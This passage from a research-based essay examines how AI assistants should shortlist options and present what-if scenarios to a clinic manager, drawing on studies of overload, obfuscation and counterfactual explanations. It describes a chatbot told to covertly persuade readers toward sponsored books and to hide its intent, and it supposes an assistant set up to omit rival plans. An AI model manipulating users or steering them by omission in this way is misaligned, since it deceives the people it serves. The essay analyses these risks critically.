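A filter can also remove the plan that the manager would have correctly chosen. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call it *counterfactual harm* when a person would have been right alone but gets the answer wrong with the system. They assume that removing wrong answers never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. Under that assumption, harm occurs only when the person's own answer is right and the system leaves it out of the options it offers.

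In data from the image-labelling experiments, every setting that removed any answers did some harm. Keeping harm to 1% of cases also meant accepting lower average accuracy, because the settings with the highest average accuracy exceeded that limit. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this harm, because it can rise when a filter helps more people than it hurts.

They also give a way to keep harm below a chosen limit. It needs *n* past cases in which people decided without the system and somebody later established the right answer. If the shortlist would have removed a person's right answer in *h* of those cases, the setting is acceptable when

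(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

For a limit of 5%, 19 past cases are enough if the shortlist would have done no harm in any of them. A hundred cases are enough if it would have done harm in no more than four. The guarantee holds on average, and only if future cases resemble past ones. The clinic's harder problem is that nobody knows for certain which of the old plans was right. The designer could use a weaker standard and count a plan as right if the managers who chose it would still choose it a year later.

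Letting the manager look beyond the shortlist may protect her less than it seems to, because she may confine herself to the list anyway. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes several ways people might use a prediction set. In one of them, the person treats everything outside the set as impossible and everything inside it as equally likely. A manager who reasons like this won't click on a link to the other seven plans.

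A better safeguard might be to ask for her ideas first. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a method that starts with the person's set of plausible answers and combines it with the AI's, while limiting how often a correct answer from the person's set is lost. In a simple version for the clinic, the manager would name one or two plans before seeing any, and the assistant would keep them on the shortlist whatever their scores.

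### When the ranker is poor

All these methods rely on scores, and a language model may become worse at comparing candidates as the list grows. In September 2026, *Overwhelmed by Choice* reported tests in which models had to find the one correct answer among 5 to 640 candidates. On a medical diagnosis task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. The accuracy of smaller models fell much faster. On a task of picking out relevant text, one of them dropped from 88.0% with 5 candidates to 28.7% with 160, while a stronger model dropped only from 99.3% to 91.2%.

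Longer lists also make prompts longer, so the researchers checked whether length alone was the cause. They kept the number of candidates fixed and added thousands of words of irrelevant text, which did far less harm than adding candidates did. The models also favoured candidates near the top. With 160 possible diagnoses, one model took 81% of its answers from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. The later the right answer appeared, the less often it replaced an earlier favourite.

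This limits how far an assistant can go in generating many options and showing only a few. Writing 160 plans instead of 12 makes an excellent plan more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to miss it when choosing the shortlist. A dozen plans should cause much less trouble, at least for a strong model. The tests also had only one correct answer each, whereas a model that misses the best of 160 plans may still pick a good one.

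Two remedies recovered about 20 percentage points with 160 candidates. In the first, the model picks a winner from each of several small groups, then compares the winners in the same way until one is left. In the second, the model chooses from the same list several times, with the candidates in a different order each time, and the software combines the answers. Both take more computing time but none of the manager's time. To produce a shortlist, the assistant could stop the first procedure when about five plans remain, though if two strong plans were in the same early group, at most one could make the list.

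A poor ranker can also stay poor without anyone noticing. In the guidelines Zhao and Xu list, Apple advises designers to learn from what people select but warns that these selections reflect only the options people could see. If evening sessions never reach the shortlist, the manager never picks one, and her record makes it look as if she doesn't want them. The random boost in the action-set method corrects this only for plans just below the cutoff. To learn about the others, the assistant would sometimes have to shortlist a plan from further down the ranking and label it as such.

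## Deciding who controls what is left out

If the manager accepts a shortlist, she lets somebody else, or a program somebody else set up, decide which plans she never sees. If she refuses it, she is back to 48 items and 24 minutes. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) expects people to face the same dilemma in nearly every part of life.

### Koralus's dilemma

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, separates agency, the ability to act effectively, from autonomy, which is ruling oneself and owning one's judgements. His argument runs as follows:

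1. Modern life confronts people with more and more decisions, while their capacity to think them through stays limited. Without help they become ineffective and lose agency. Refusing AI is no escape if their competitors use it.
2. An AI that frames and recommends choices restores their effectiveness. But the priorities that decide where they end up then come from outside them, and they lose autonomy. He calls the result "autocomplete for life".
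3. Losing either one tends to wear away the other.

One apparent solution is a *nudge*, in which the assistant steers people towards what is good for them while leaving every option open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges partly by arguing that they are inevitable, since every choice has to appear in some form. Koralus replies that the form often doesn't affect what people choose, and that an unplanned arrangement differs from one designed to influence them.

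He thinks AI makes nudging more dangerous. If everyone gets a different nudge, people can't compare their experiences and object together. If the system selects options by fixed criteria, people stop learning about the ones it leaves out. And if many assistants apply the same criteria, sellers have a reason to game them. Companies already sell advice on how to appear in ChatGPT's answers.

Koralus would rather have assistants ask questions, as Socrates did. The aim is *erotetic equilibrium*, a state in which a person's judgement would stay the same whichever of an appropriate range of further questions she considered. She doesn't have to consider them all. Someone who has stocked the fridge with care can pick dinner from it without much thought, because reflection wouldn't change the choice. A delivery app that advertises today's most popular dish can sway the same person through fear of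 missing out, which isn't a reason they would stand by later.

The clinic's assistant might therefore ask whether older patients read text messages and whether the nurses would accept evening work. Koralus wants communities of truth-seekers to develop sets of such questions, which each user can adopt and control. He also wants privacy and a market in which people can choose between assistants.

However, questions take attention too. Koralus accepts that asking them without limit leads to "decision paralysis", but he gives no rule for when to stop. At a minute each, 12 questions would use up half the manager's time.

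A more serious objection is that whoever picks the questions can steer the manager just as effectively as whoever picks the plans. An assistant that asks about the nurses' evenings but never about the budget favours some plans over others. Koralus recognises this danger and answers that the assistant must be seeking the truth, but the manager can't easily check whether it is. Ownership and competition would help, but he proposes a design without testing it.

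Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI can shape which futures seem realistic or desirable before a person starts choosing, so she may have plenty of options and still not be making a decision of her own. Ji has in mind decisions that are hard to reverse, such as choosing a career, whereas a trial of text reminders is much easier to reverse.

The dilemma is also less severe when a person already knows what she wants. If the manager chooses her three minimum requirements and the assistant applies them honestly, she reads about fewer options but still decides what matters to her.

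### Confusing people on purpose

Sellers can profit when buyers have too much to consider. *Attention manipulation and information overload* (Persson, 2018) models a buyer with limited attention and several sellers who compete for it. As making an offer gets cheaper, the buyer at first gains from having more choice. Then sellers with worse offers join in, and she has to work to find the good ones. Eventually the search isn't worth the effort, and she picks offers to examine at random. No seller needs to intend this, and AI that writes offers at almost no expense would move a market in the same direction.

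A single seller may also overload a buyer deliberately. In Persson's model, a seller whom the law requires to reveal an unwelcome fact buries it among irrelevant ones. If the law also requires plain wording, he can make the product itself more complicated. A buyer may therefore do better by limiting who can reach her, even if she loses some options.

*Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) documented such tactics among shops that sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a price-comparison site. When Pricewatch ranked offers by item price alone, some shops listed a memory module at $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout. Pricewatch capped the standard shipping fee at $11, and later ranked offers by the total price. Shops also attracted customers with a cheap, low-quality module, then sent them to a page where several upgrades were already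 selected.

When a shop raised the price of its cheapest modules by 1%, it lost roughly 20% of its sales of them. A simple calculation from that figure predicts margins of 3% to 6%, but the firm that supplied the data averaged about 12%. Confusion may explain only part of the gap, because selling upgrades can raise margins even when shoppers work out every price.

Kalayci and Potters (2011), in *Buyer confusion and market prices*, isolated the effect of confusion in a laboratory market. Sellers could add attributes at no cost that were worth nothing to buyers. When goods had more attributes, buyers made more bad choices and prices were higher.

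An AI assistant can read small print that a person would skip, but sellers can respond. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, had language models play car renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The companies could hide fees and make an unwanted extra hard to cancel. Assistants raised the share of renters who cancelled in time from 36% to 97%. When a company accepted cancellations only by phone, however, the share was at most 13%.

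In 30 simulated markets, assistants saved their users $13.70 a day while the companies' behaviour stayed fixed, and $8.70 once the companies adapted. The companies recovered the money mainly by raising their advertised rates, and they cut the hidden fees. This is fairly encouraging, but unlike real shoppers, who almost never read the small print, the simulated renters read it on 82.5% of days.

Outside simulations, the closest documented case involves officials rather than shoppers. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that bots sent 76% of the responses to a British government consultation on smoking and vaping in 2023. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the health department flagged 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, nearly all of them opposed to restrictions on disposable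 vapes, and ignored them when making its decision.

The researchers couldn't verify that the responses had been flagged correctly or identify the sender. The flagged responses contained only ticked boxes, which a simple script could have produced, although the *Guardian* called the senders AI bots. The case is good evidence that automation makes flooding easy, but weak evidence about whether sellers are using AI to overload customers.

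### Steering by omission

Whoever makes the shortlist can also gain by showing too little. Suppose the clinic's assistant comes from a company that sells booking software. The software plan scored 42, the lowest of the five. The company could make it look better without any false claims by setting the assistant to leave out the reminders, the nurse and the evening session, and to show the software beside weaker plans.

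There is little direct evidence on how often this happens or how well it works. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that agents will influence prices by recommending products selectively. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) notes that platforms decide which products an AI shopper considers, but it simulates only the later stage, when the shopper chooses among visible products.

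The closest evidence comes from experiments on advertising. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked those books higher, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot that put them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which isn't a significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to pick the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%.

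Position alone had little effect, so a designer who checks only the order of the options could miss most of the steering. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when it was instructed to hide its intent. A missing plan would presumably be even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen would raise suspicion.

The harm to these readers was probably small, though a clinic that buys the wrong software has more to lose. The readers were as willing as other participants to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, and learning about the sponsorship lowered the share who kept it by only about five percentage points.

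### When an agent chooses for its user

An assistant may leave out unusual options even if nobody pays to influence it. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Basic B**** Effect*, using agents that chose on people's behalf.

The first study used the records of 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose one page from each of 50 pairs of pages that the user already followed. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised agent had the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random.

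In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from each of three lists, containing 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. They made 12,097 choices in all. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, then chose the same number of items from the same lists. Its personalised version had a summary of each person's past ChatGPT conversations.

Matz and colleagues called a choice distinctive if few other people shared it. They measured topical diversity by how evenly a person's choices were spread over categories. With *k* categories and a share *pᵢ* of the choices in each, the measure is

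−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *k*

This measure is 0 if every choice falls in one category and 1 if the choices are spread evenly across categories. Psychological diversity measures how much the choices differ in the kinds of personality associated with them. The table gives Cohen's *d* for each agent compared with the human baseline, and a negative number means the choices were less distinctive or less diverse.

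| Study and agent | Distinctiveness | Topical diversity | Psychological diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Facebook pages, personalised | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Films, books and podcasts, personalised | +0.74 | About 0 | −0.18 |

The paper's title suggests that agents flatten people's choices in general, but only the personalised agent in the first study scored lower on all three measures, and those effects were small. The second study is the better comparison because people really chose from the same list as the agents. In that study, the generic agent gave everyone much the same popular titles, though its picks ranged more widely than people's own. The personalised agent picked less popular titles but kept each person within a narrower range.

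Losses were larger when the agents picked items one at a time instead of all together. A decision loop also makes one choice at a time, so an assistant that repeatedly picks the most likely plan could narrow the range of plans a clinic tries without making an obvious mistake.

Before choosing, participants could see all 150 items, some in random order and others in an order set by ChatGPT. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or diverse their choices were. This supports Koralus's point that presentation often doesn't matter, and is a reason to let people see the full list. But browsing for films is pleasant and these participants weren't in a hurry, so the result may not hold for more tedious or urgent choices.

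### Options on a par

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that AI cannot settle some choices even with perfect information. He doesn't object to shortlists when one option is best, because a person can rationally stop searching once further search isn't worth the time. He is concerned about options that the philosopher Ruth Chang calls *on a par*, which are comparable in value even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

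Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a physician, which stands for helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which stands for pursuing truth. For many people, a slightly higher salary in one career wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if the two were exactly equal.

In such a case, the reasons a person already has don't determine what to choose. According to Chang, the person can *drift*, taking one option without endorsing anything about it, or *commit*, giving herself a new reason to choose one. She might do this by deciding to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. A conversation with an AI may help her find that reason, but she has to adopt it herself.

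An assistant that learns from a user's past choices may still rank options that she should have decided between for herself. Someone who has committed to tennis over football will go on choosing tennis, just like someone who always preferred it, and the assistant can't distinguish the two from their choices alone.

The clinic's scores could hide a decision of this kind. Suppose the assistant rates each plan for speed and for personal contact with patients, and gives speed 75% of the weight. The plan with one reminder scores 90 for speed and 58 for contact, or 82 overall. The plan with a nurse at the door scores 71 and 95, or 77 overall. If speed had half the weight, the nurse plan would rank first, with 83 to the reminder's 74. The order changes when the weight on speed falls below about 66%, and the clinic can't work out the right weight from its appointment records.

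Not every hard choice involves parity. Philosophers also attribute hard choices to vague concepts, values that can't be compared at all, or ignorance. If the manager hesitates because she doesn't know whether patients read their messages, the assistant can help her find out. It should look for missing facts before it calls the choice between two plans a matter of commitment.

When shortening a list, the assistant can safely remove plans that fail her minimum requirements and, if its estimates are right, plans that are worse than another in every way she cares about. If the order of the remaining plans depends on how she weighs different values, it should keep at least one plan of each kind. Villiger suggests AI could flag possible cases of parity when the values differ in kind and neither outweighs the other. The clinic's assistant would then show the reminder and the nurse side by side,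 explain what each is good for, and leave out the scores of 82 and 77.

### What the safeguards cost

The table compares five safeguards against a bad or biased shortlist. The times are rough estimates for a clinic where the assistant shows five of 12 plans and each plan takes two minutes to read.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main weakness | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria the manager sets | Someone else's priorities | Doesn't catch false estimates | About two minutes at the start |
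| Count of removed plans, with reasons | Removal she doesn't know about | Misses plans the assistant never wrote | About 15 seconds |
| Access to the full list | Good plans removed by mistake or on purpose | She may never open it | None unless she opens it, then 14 minutes for the other seven plans |
| Disclosure of payments | Hidden sponsorship | People may follow the advice anyway | A few seconds per label |
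| Second ranker | Errors or bias in the first ranking | May share the same faults | None if the two agree, otherwise two minutes per added plan |

A manager gains the most autonomy by setting the criteria herself, because her priorities then replace the assistant's. A strict rule such as the action-set method also restricts her choices, but it does so based on the AI's scores. Matz and colleagues suggest adding a control for how far the assistant should explore beyond the usual choices. That would suit a manager who wants one unfamiliar plan on each list.

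The count of removed plans should fit on one line, such as "7 removed: 4 over budget, 2 need weekend shifts, 1 near-duplicate". With a paragraph about each one, the user would have to do the reading that the shortlist was supposed to save. A dishonest supplier could also use those paragraphs to hide the important reason among the others, as in Persson's model.

Access to the full list can protect the manager even if she never uses it, as long as someone else does. A nurse could review the removed plans once a month, or an outside auditor could compare the lists of many clinics. This would also help with Koralus's worry that people who see different things can't object together.

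Disclosing payments is a weak safeguard on its own. Salvi and colleagues warned some participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". Of those participants, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of participants given no warning or labels, a difference that chance could explain. Readers who see a label must still work out how far to discount the advice. A rule that payments may not affect the shortlist or its wording requires no attention from the manager, but somebody has to enforce it.

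A second ranker must see all 12 plans, since one that sees only the shortlist can't detect an omission. It should also come from a different supplier, because the same tricks may work on similar models. Adding more AI doesn't always improve protection. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports that shopping agents got worse outcomes for consumers when given more search results.

Sellers may also adapt to a safeguard. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulated an AI buyer that chose between two subscriptions with complicated fees. With a calculator, it made the best choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% when it received verified total prices instead. Ning then worked out which prices and wording would earn sellers the most against each kind of buyer. In the worst case, consumers gained 53 units with verified totals and 33 with the calculator.

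The ranking reversed because sellers' profits depend on which mistakes a buyer makes as well as how many. The result is tentative because repeating the analysis on resampled scenarios gave a range of estimates that included zero difference. But a designer who tests safeguards only on a fixed set of offers could still choose the wrong safeguard.

For a routine choice, the clinic could manage with the manager's own criteria, the one-line count and a ban on paid placement, which together take her little more than two minutes. A second ranker makes more sense before a decision such as buying the booking software, where a supplier has money at stake and the clinic would find it hard to reverse the decision.

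## Presenting plans and what-if scenarios for comparison

The clinic's assistant wrote three what-if scenarios for each plan, but it could easily have written more. Suppose every plan depends on five yes-or-no assumptions: whether demand rises by a tenth, whether a nurse leaves, whether wages go up, whether most patients read text messages, and whether the building closes early. Each plan then has 2⁵ = 32 cases, and the 12 plans have 384. At two minutes a case, the manager would need almost 13 hours to read them. Cutting the list to three plans would still leave 96 cases, and adding a sixth assumption would double that number.

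The software can work through all of these cases without showing them, so the designer mainly needs a rule for choosing which few to show.

### Scenarios that could change the choice

A scenario helps the manager choose only if it could change which plan she picks. The *value of information* is how much better she can expect to do by learning something before she chooses. Suppose she cares a good deal about personal contact with patients. She rates the nurse at the door at 10 points if staff stay and 4 if they leave, and text reminders at 8 points either way. The chance that staff leave is 0.2.

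If she has to choose without knowing, the nurse plan is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 on average. That beats 8, so she picks it. If she could find out first, she would keep the nurse plan when staff stay and switch to reminders when they leave, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. The staffing scenario is therefore worth 0.8 points. (She switches one time in five and gains 4 points when she does.)

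Now suppose a rise in demand would lower both plans' scores by one point. The nurse plan stays ahead whether or not demand rises, so this scenario does not help anyone choose between the plans, even if the rise is very likely.

The figure of 0.8 assumes that she can find out for certain whether staff will leave. If she can only ask the nurses, and they would warn her of three in four departures with no false alarms, asking is worth three-quarters as much, or 0.6. Even if she can't ask anyone, the scenario may help her correct the assistant's guess about the chance of losing staff. If that chance is *p*, the nurse plan is worth 10 − 6*p*, which is less than the 8 for reminders when *p* is more than a third. If she knows that one of the nurses is looking for another job, she may put the chance at a half, which makes reminders the better choice. So the most useful scenario may be a single line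 giving the break-even point: the nurse plan is better unless the chance of losing staff is above one in three.

Two assumptions can also change which plan comes out ahead when neither would do so alone. If higher wages and early closing would each take half a point off the nurse plan, either one would leave it ahead, at 8.3 to 8, but both together would put it behind, at 7.8. The assistant should therefore check combinations as well as single assumptions.

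The rule covers only this choice. A scenario that doesn't change the choice may still help the manager defend her decision to the nurses or spot a mistake in the assistant's reasoning. One line listing the assumptions that made no difference should be enough for that.

### The paths an agent didn't take

Assistants also make assumptions they never mention. In an example from *Agentic Path Maps*, a teacher asks an AI agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a price, the teacher checks it against the website, and the agent buys the tickets. The teacher has to pay a surcharge on arrival because the agent had assumed all the children lived in the state.

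The paper tested whether people judge an agent's results better when they can see what else it might have done. The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each looked at two questions that a data-analysis agent had analyzed: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a capuchin monkey group affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, with answers ranging from negative to positive. On one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the lowest or the highest. On the other, they saw either all nine or just the lowest, the median and the highest. They gave their own estimates before and after seeing the analyses.

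People relied less on extreme results when they saw several analyses. The weight they gave an extreme result fell by 0.28 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). They also ended up closer to the median of the nine analyses. But they spent 138 seconds longer on the display and reported more mental load. On nine-point scales, load from the task itself rose by 0.67 and load from how the screen presented it rose by 0.41. The productive effort that goes with learning rose by 0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

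When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative, such as a different statistical model. Ten more said vaguely that they would change the model or the variables. So a designer can't count on the manager to think of the missing alternatives herself. But not everyone who saw several analyses used them well. Some reasonably became less certain, while others looked for the one "correct" analysis, and one person picked the analysis closest to what they already believed.

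The comparison favours the longer display because the single analysis was always extreme. A single middling result would have misled people less. The median is also not necessarily correct. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to reduce reliance on extremes a little further and add to the load, but each group had about 24 people, so chance could explain all of these differences. Three is a sensible number to start with, which for one of the clinic's plans could be a bad, a middling and a good case.

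### Two counterfactuals or twenty-three

Most experiments that vary the number of scenarios concern *counterfactual explanations*, which describe what would have changed a computer program's decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that the program would have approved her loan if her income had been $70,000 instead of $56,000. Because these explanations are about decisions already made, the results apply only loosely to scenarios about the future.

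In *The Effect of Diversity in Counterfactual Machine Learning Explanations*, Tompkins, Singh and Miller gave 208 people 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 counterfactuals for each of a program's decisions on eight loan applicants. The participants then predicted the program's decisions on eight new applicants without explanations. Those who had seen two counterfactuals understood the program best, and those who had seen many said they would have liked fewer. Making the counterfactuals more varied improved neither understanding nor trust. The groups were small, with 25 people seeing one counterfactual and 44 seeing eight, so the best number could well be three rather than two.

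In a thesis experiment, Bove (2023) seems to have found the opposite. The 109 participants read about a rejected loan application and answered seven questions about the explanation. Those shown one counterfactual averaged 4.16 correct answers, and those shown 23 averaged 5.14. A third group, which saw 23 counterfactuals with feasibility ratings and buttons for sorting and filtering, averaged 5.0. The abstract of the conference version, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023), also reports higher satisfaction with several counterfactuals. However, the thesis shows a significant rise only for the group with the extra tools.

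The two results are compatible. Bove tested no number of examples between 1 and 23, so two or three might have worked as well as 23. Bove's participants could also look at the examples while they answered, whereas those in the other study had to remember what they had learned and apply it to new cases. People may be able to consult a long list of examples without difficulty and still find it hard to learn from.

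Comments from Bove's participants show what went wrong with 23. Of the people who had the plain list, 17 called the explanations complex, and one complained that the examples were "a bit scattered all over the interface". Eight people in that group, and seven in the group with the tools, combined separate examples. One of them thought the applicant should borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, although each change came from a different example. A manager could likewise read three scenarios as one forecast, so each should be labelled as an alternative to the others. Ten people with the tools picked out the most feasible examples, compared with four without them, so the tools did help with that.

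*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) tested sets of 1 to 30 options on simulated loan applicants and found that as few as three options could satisfy a large share of the applicants. Simulated applicants don't get tired, so this is evidence about how many people a set can satisfy, not about overload. The result also depends on choosing the three options well. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the usual measure, how small a change is, matches people's preferences poorly. A measure built around users' preferences predicted their preferred alternative 84% of the time.

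There is also some support for giving a range instead of single points. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with help from an AI model. Each participant got no explanation, a list of the features that mattered most, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual that gave a range of values. Only the people given ranges made significantly better estimates than those given no explanation. But the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't establish the "superiority" of ranges claimed in the abstract, and it offers only modest support for the break-even line.

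### Laying the plans out

Descriptions written separately for each plan tend to cover different things. If the assistant describes patient contact for the nurse and expense for the reminders, the manager can't compare the two plans on either. Misuraca and colleagues report in their review that attributes unique to one option make comparison harder and are associated with more postponed choices. The assistant can avoid this by describing every plan by the same attributes and writing "not known" where it has no estimate. They also cite an experiment in which people choosing from a highly varied set were more satisfied, and readier to choose, when the information was organized by attribute instead of by option. However, each extra attribute adds to the load, so the assistant should omit any that are the same for all the plans.

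Grouping the options also helps, apparently even without informative labels. In one experiment the review describes, sorting a large set into categories reduced overload just as much when the categories had meaningless names such as A and B. I still expect useful names to help the manager more, because she can skip a whole group once she knows what is in it.

An assistant can group scenarios too. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) describes a program that predicts illness in dairy cows. The program could give the farmer a different threshold for each of five cows, such as a cell count of 19 for one and 74 for another. The paper proposes one threshold, 54, that works for all five. In its user study, such shared explanations helped people learn how the system works. Similarly, if losing a nurse would hurt four of the clinic's plans, the assistant can say so once.

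According to the review, people felt less overloaded and more satisfied when they saw small sets of options before large ones than when they saw the large sets first. This order suits the decision loop, in which one choice follows another. The assistant could ask the manager to choose between two kinds of plan before asking her to pick from ten wordings for a text message.

How much text each plan needs is less clear. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (*Less or More*, 2025) studied 44 people using a simulated smartwatch that recommended actions. Explanations cut down to a few labelled items, such as the user's location and goal, took less time and effort than full sentences, but people found them less satisfying because they lacked detail. People also accepted more recommendations when the short explanations were always visible, which is good only if the recommendations are good.

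*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reports two experiments with 54 people each. Participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time, took notes, and could ask an assistant to summarise them, either as a short gist or in detail. They chose more accurately and confidently with the assistant than without it, especially when useful facts turned up unpredictably. Detailed summaries encouraged people to keep searching. Gists seemed to reduce unnecessary searching, though this was only a tendency in the data. A short summary with the details one click away looks like the best compromise, because it can help managers in a hurry stop searching while letting those with doubts check further.

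It is worth giving the user a box for testing one more assumption, but probably not a panel of sliders for building her own scenarios. In a study of loan applications, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, found that people saw a guided interface as more efficient than one for free exploration, but felt less free to experiment. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, let some of their 64 participants set the weights and exclusions that shaped the counterfactuals. Those participants reported the most mental demand and frustration and understood no more than the others.

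### How a comparison can mislead

Scenarios can look varied without differing in any way that matters. *DCFO* (2025), which presents a method for explaining unusual data points, notes that counterfactuals with only tiny differences are in practice the same. Its method divides the data into regions and keeps at most one counterfactual from each. Similarly, if scenarios in which the clinic's demand rises by 8%, 10% and 12% all lead to the same choice for the same reason, presenting one of them is enough.

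Cherry-picking is harder to prevent. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define a cherry-picked explanation as one that doesn't come first under the provider's stated rule. In their example, a lender, Bob, rejects Alice's application and truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said that he prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own rule he should have told her about the change in gender instead.

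A provider can pick the ranking rule after seeing the results. In one of their examples, two reasonable-sounding rules favor different explanations: changing the fewest features puts one involving gender first, while making the smallest overall change puts one without gender first. They found that an auditor often could not detect cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure, because valid explanations vary so much.

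A supplier of booking software could do something similar at the clinic by testing its own plan against rising demand, which the software handles well, but testing rival plans against staff leaving. Nobody is likely to notice this afterwards, so the clinic should settle the assumptions before the assistant calculates anything, and test every plan against all of them.

Accurate summaries can also hide the deciding difference. The averages of 8.8 and 8 make the nurse plan look slightly better but omit the one fact that should make the manager hesitate. Counting cases is even more misleading. If the nurse plan leads whenever staff stay and trails whenever they leave, it leads in 16 of the 32 cases, which suggests even odds, although the chance that staff stay is 80%. *Agentic Path Maps* similarly warns that combined displays can blur the difference between what is possible and what is probable.

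A clear scenario can also draw attention away from something that isn't in it. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos asked people to act as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. The counsellors chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, with the goal of getting the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. They saw either a ranked list of the skills that had counted most or two counterfactuals, each showing a set of skills that would have got the student accepted. The program that produced these explanations had no information about the course timetable.

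With the counterfactuals, 88.1% of the new applications succeeded, compared with 72.3% with the list. But when the timetable made both counterfactual examples slow to complete, counsellors who had them took 2.95 semesters on average, compared with 2.36 for those with the list. When one of the two examples fitted the timetable, counsellors with the counterfactuals were faster, at 2.13 semesters compared with 2.34. Three-quarters of the participants preferred the counterfactuals. Two precise examples therefore help when at least one suits the person's circumstances, but people tend to follow them even when neither does. The clinic's assistant has no information about the nurses' plans, just as that program had none about the timetable, so it should ask the nurses.

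### The 48 items on one screen

Nobody has tested all of this advice together, but it is specific enough to guide a redesign of the manager's screen. In the redesign, the assistant shows her the best plan of each kind, three in all. It works through the 32 cases for each plan and keeps what could change her choice. The figures here are invented.

The top line reads: "On your priorities, the nurse plan comes first, unless the chance of a nurse leaving is above one in three. Then reminders do. Do you know of anyone who might leave?" Below it is a table:

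| | Text reminder | Nurse at the door | Evening session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per patient | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Minutes saved if a nurse leaves | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of this year's spare budget | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Extra work for staff | Almost none | One nurse every morning | One evening a week |
| Personal contact with patients | Less | More | About the same |

Three short lines follow the table:

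- "Higher demand, higher wages, unread messages or early closing would not change the order on their own. Higher wages and early closing together would, narrowly."
- "Two more plans meet your limits: two reminders, and new booking software."
- "7 removed: 4 over budget, 2 need weekend shifts, 1 near-duplicate."

Each plan's name opens its full description, and a box at the bottom lets her test one more assumption.

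The table includes the second row because no other scenario could change her choice by itself. The evening session never comes first on these figures, but it stays in the table because she may know something about her nurses that would move it up. The table has no total scores, so she can see that reminders save more time and that the nurse plan leads only because of how much she values personal contact. If she hasn't told the assistant her priorities, it can't work out the top line, so it should omit that line and ask what her priorities are.

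She could probably read this screen in about five minutes, and the full description of her favourite in another two. That leaves 17 of her 24 minutes, enough to ask the nurses whether any of them is thinking of leaving.

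## Limiting how fast decisions reach a person

The manager can deal with the redesigned screen in about seven minutes. But soon after she chooses, the assistant returns with more proposals. Even if every screen is short and clear, she may get too many in a day. A designer can set a *rate limit*, a cap on how many options or decisions reach a person in a given time.

### Load over a working day

In March 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry", or mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity" (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that work requiring a lot of AI oversight was associated with 14% more mental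 effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Julie Bedard of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that people felt "like there were too many decisions to make".

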